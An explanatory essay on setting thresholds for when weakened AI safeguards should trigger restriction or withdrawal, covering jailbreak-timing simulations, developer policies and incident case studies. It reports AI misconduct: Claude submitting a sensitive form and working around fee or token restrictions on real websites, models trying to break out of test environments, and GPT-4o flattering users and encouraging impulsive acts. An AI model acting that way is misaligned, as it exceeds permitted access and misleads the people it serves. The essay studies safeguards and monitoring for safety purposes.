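The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold *T*. It keeps testing the safeguards after release, because many more people are then looking for weaknesses and sharing what they find. If it predicts from these tests that the risk will exceed *T*, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

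Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments to check whether a month is short enough. In each one, people start their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the assistant behave as if it had no safeguards. The risk then rises gradually to its new level, because people still have to do the rest of the work. It passes *T* three months after the jailbreak appears.

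If the developer needs one month to respond, it has two months left to notice the jailbreak. Annual testing would be too infrequent, but continuous testing that found the jailbreak within a few weeks would leave a comfortable margin. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing, for example through a bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. They also suggest that developers practise the response before release. This is sensible, since a developer has little reason to rely on a plan to restrict access within a month if it has never tried to carry it out.

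The three months come from example inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response an arbitrary stand-in. A real developer can use the simulation's method to calculate the deadline for its own response.

### When the harm is faster than the response

The hypothetical cyberattack would fail this test. If the safeguards collapsed completely, a person would need only 20 days for the attack, so the yearly rate of damage would pass *T* within 20 days. A developer that took a month to act would be too late even if it discovered the jailbreak on the first day.

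Crossing *T* briefly might be tolerable if *T* limited total damage over a year. An uplift of $50 million a year adds only about $4 million of expected damage in 30 days. But if the news drew a year's worth of attempts in the first week, those 50 attempts alone would cause an expected $60 million of damage, and most of the successful attackers would finish within the 30 days.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast harms as an open question. In such cases, a developer has to rely more on prevention, for example by requiring much stronger safeguards before release, withholding the dangerous capability from the general public, or removing it from the model.

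Developers can also automate their response. After 2026 security incidents in which AI models misbehaved, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (Fortune, 2026). If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that acts sooner. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

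Both systems have preset triggers for single events and response times, but neither sets a limit on the failure rate. As at the Buncefield fuel depot, the alarm also has to be independent of what it checks. The developer therefore needs another way to learn of jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, such as the red team or the bounty programme.

### What developers have promised

The written rules for developers rely more on judgement than on a number like *T*. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it have to decide what level of risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that accounts for how people may circumvent the safeguards. They also have to state the foreseeable conditions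 under which their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold.

Under the Code, a developer has to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report every six months regardless. If the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, its options include restricting or withdrawing the model. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or how much weaker the safeguards must get before the change is material. The developer in the example could settle both questions by stating that it will reassess the risk if evasion takes less than 45 days, 15 days above the limit.

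Anthropic's policy once came close to requiring a numerical threshold. When the company introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, the policy required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was still within the accepted range of risk. In its report on those safeguards, Anthropic warned that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically" and promised to keep monitoring whether they were sufficient.

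Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These reports can document a decline after it happens, but they are too infrequent to detect it in time. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, if the safeguards collapsed the day after a report, the risk would pass *T* at about the time of the next report or well before it.

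### Stronger models and weaker safeguards

Most thresholds in developers' policies concern how capable a model is. A capability threshold marks the point at which a new model has become dangerous enough to need more protection. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, uses the term "alert threshold" for a test score that gives warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A degradation threshold applies when the model stays the same but its protection gets weaker.

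In the uplift model, the total time is the time needed to do the work, which falls as the AI model becomes more capable, plus the time needed to evade the safeguards, which falls as they weaken. In the cyberattack example, this total has to be at least 50 days. If a new AI model cut the work from 20 days to 10, evasion would have to take at least 40 days instead of 30. Safeguards that took 35 days to evade would have been adequate for the old model but not for the new one, even though nobody had found a new weakness in them. The developer therefore has to recalculate the degradation threshold with every major release.

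Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Under the old policy, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a capability threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". That reason could also apply to commitments about safeguards.

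OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The uplift model would permit this, which is a weakness. It measures how much risk an assistant adds to the risk that would exist without it, and a competitor's unsafe assistant raises that baseline. If the competitor's assistant let people finish the preparations in 50 days, the baseline in the example would rise from $10 million to $30 million. The first developer could then weaken its own safeguards until the total reached $50 million and still report an uplift of $20 million. A third developer could then use $50 million as its baseline. To prevent this, a regulator would have to limit the total risk as well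 as each company's contribution.

Outsiders would also need access to the test results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees. Amodei is mainly concerned with models becoming more capable, but embedded evaluators could also check how long the red team needed last month and whether the company acted on the result.

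### OpenAI's rollback of a flattering model

In practice, people's judgement has decided most withdrawals. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

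OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well on standard tests before its release, and that the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update, trusting the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

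After the release, staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its account, OpenAI mentions no preset numerical threshold that triggered the rollback.

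A threshold on the existing metrics would not have helped. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so the same change that made the behaviour worse also raised approval. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI believes probably amplified the problem.

A useful indicator would have to measure the behaviour directly, for example by counting how often the model endorses an obviously bad plan. If the old version did so in 5% of 1,000 test conversations and the new one in 10%, the difference would be far too large to be chance. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release. It also wants to be able to block a release because of testers' impressions, even when the test results look good. That is a reasonable complement to a threshold, because testers can notice a problem that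 nobody has thought to measure.

### Anthropic's degraded answers

In August and early September 2025, three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the first to 5 August, when the company began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The other two faults, introduced on 25 and 26 August, sometimes produced errors such as Thai characters in an English answer.

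Users started to complain in early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation. It reversed the first faulty change on 2 September and began deploying a fix for the server fault on 4 September, 30 days after that fault appeared. Here too, the account mentions a judgement that the complaints were no longer normal but no preset trigger.

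Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A decline is also hard to detect when it affects few requests. Suppose an assistant normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a request sent to the wrong server is 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points, and a test would need about 1.5 million questions to detect the fall with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If 16% are misrouted, accuracy falls by 1.6 points and about 3,900 questions are enough.

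Averages also hid how unevenly the fault affected people. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

A count of misdirected requests would have been much more sensitive than any test of the answers. The normal value is close to zero, so even 0.8% would have stood out on the first day. This is easy to see in hindsight, but a developer can set such a threshold only if its hazard analysis includes the fault. Anthropic's remedies include using more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

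The company also found that its privacy rules had slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers may read users' conversations. An operator that plans to audit a random sample of cases, as a hospital might, needs to arrange in advance how to do so without violating users' privacy.

### Withdrawing Fable and disconnecting the tests

The clearest case of a model being withdrawn over weakened safeguards came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using it. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the order followed warnings from Amazon researchers, who had reportedly bypassed the safeguards and reached cyberattack capabilities.

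Anthropic objected that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks and that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had considered the version without these safeguards too dangerous for general release. The two sides were using different baselines, since improved safeguards may still be inadequate if the model behind them is also more dangerous. A published threshold for the effort needed to evade the safeguards, and a test result to compare with it, would have made the dispute more concrete.

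The government's order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer that wants to restrict a model to some users or uses has to build the means to do so in advance, or its only option will be to withdraw the model.

Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The US commerce secretary said the government had spent that time working with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). As a condition for returning to service, such alignment is no more measurable than the concern that led to the withdrawal.

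In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

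The company described kinds of behaviour, not a rate that had passed a limit, so this suspension too looks like a judgement. It is easier to justify on weak evidence than withdrawing a product, because customers can keep using the assistant. The company could also have easily written a single-event rule, like the one suggested for Cruise, under which one unauthorised action on a real website ends internet access for that type of test until somebody finds the cause.

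### An objection from safety engineers

Some safety engineers think AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine safety cases for the most capable AI models, including an influential 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues, and object that they concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. In many AI safety cases, by contrast, the developer argues little more than that it looked for dangerous behaviour in the model and didn't find enough to block its release.

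The misuse safety case addresses part of this criticism, since its developer keeps testing after release and has to act on the results. But it starts with a model that already has dangerous capabilities and relies mainly on safeguards. Feakins and colleagues would first ask whether the developer could eliminate the hazard, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. They would turn to safeguards only after that, and somebody would have to take responsibility for the remaining risk. Clymer and colleagues mention removing dangerous knowledge as an alternative, but they doubt that current methods are reliable, partly because the same knowledge often has harmless uses.

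Others doubt that safety cases are useful for AI at all. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already does this, from the start of development until the system is retired. Bowen and colleagues had suggested that testing can stop once a developer has one convincing safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that in established safety engineering, the assessment continues for as long as the system is in use.

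These replies are convincing about how safety cases should work, but a company under commercial pressure may still write one to justify a decision it has already made. A threshold makes this harder only if the company sets it before it knows the result.

Feakins and colleagues don't offer a way to calculate *T*. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such uncertain systems, and they regard the lack of standards for deriving safety requirements as one of the biggest obstacles. Their approach helps more with deciding which hazards need a threshold. They criticise definitions that count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, because these exclude the psychological harm that a sycophantic assistant can cause.

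OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the April 2025 update. If it had kept a hazard log like those in English hospitals, the entry for sycophancy would have been missing a test and its threshold.
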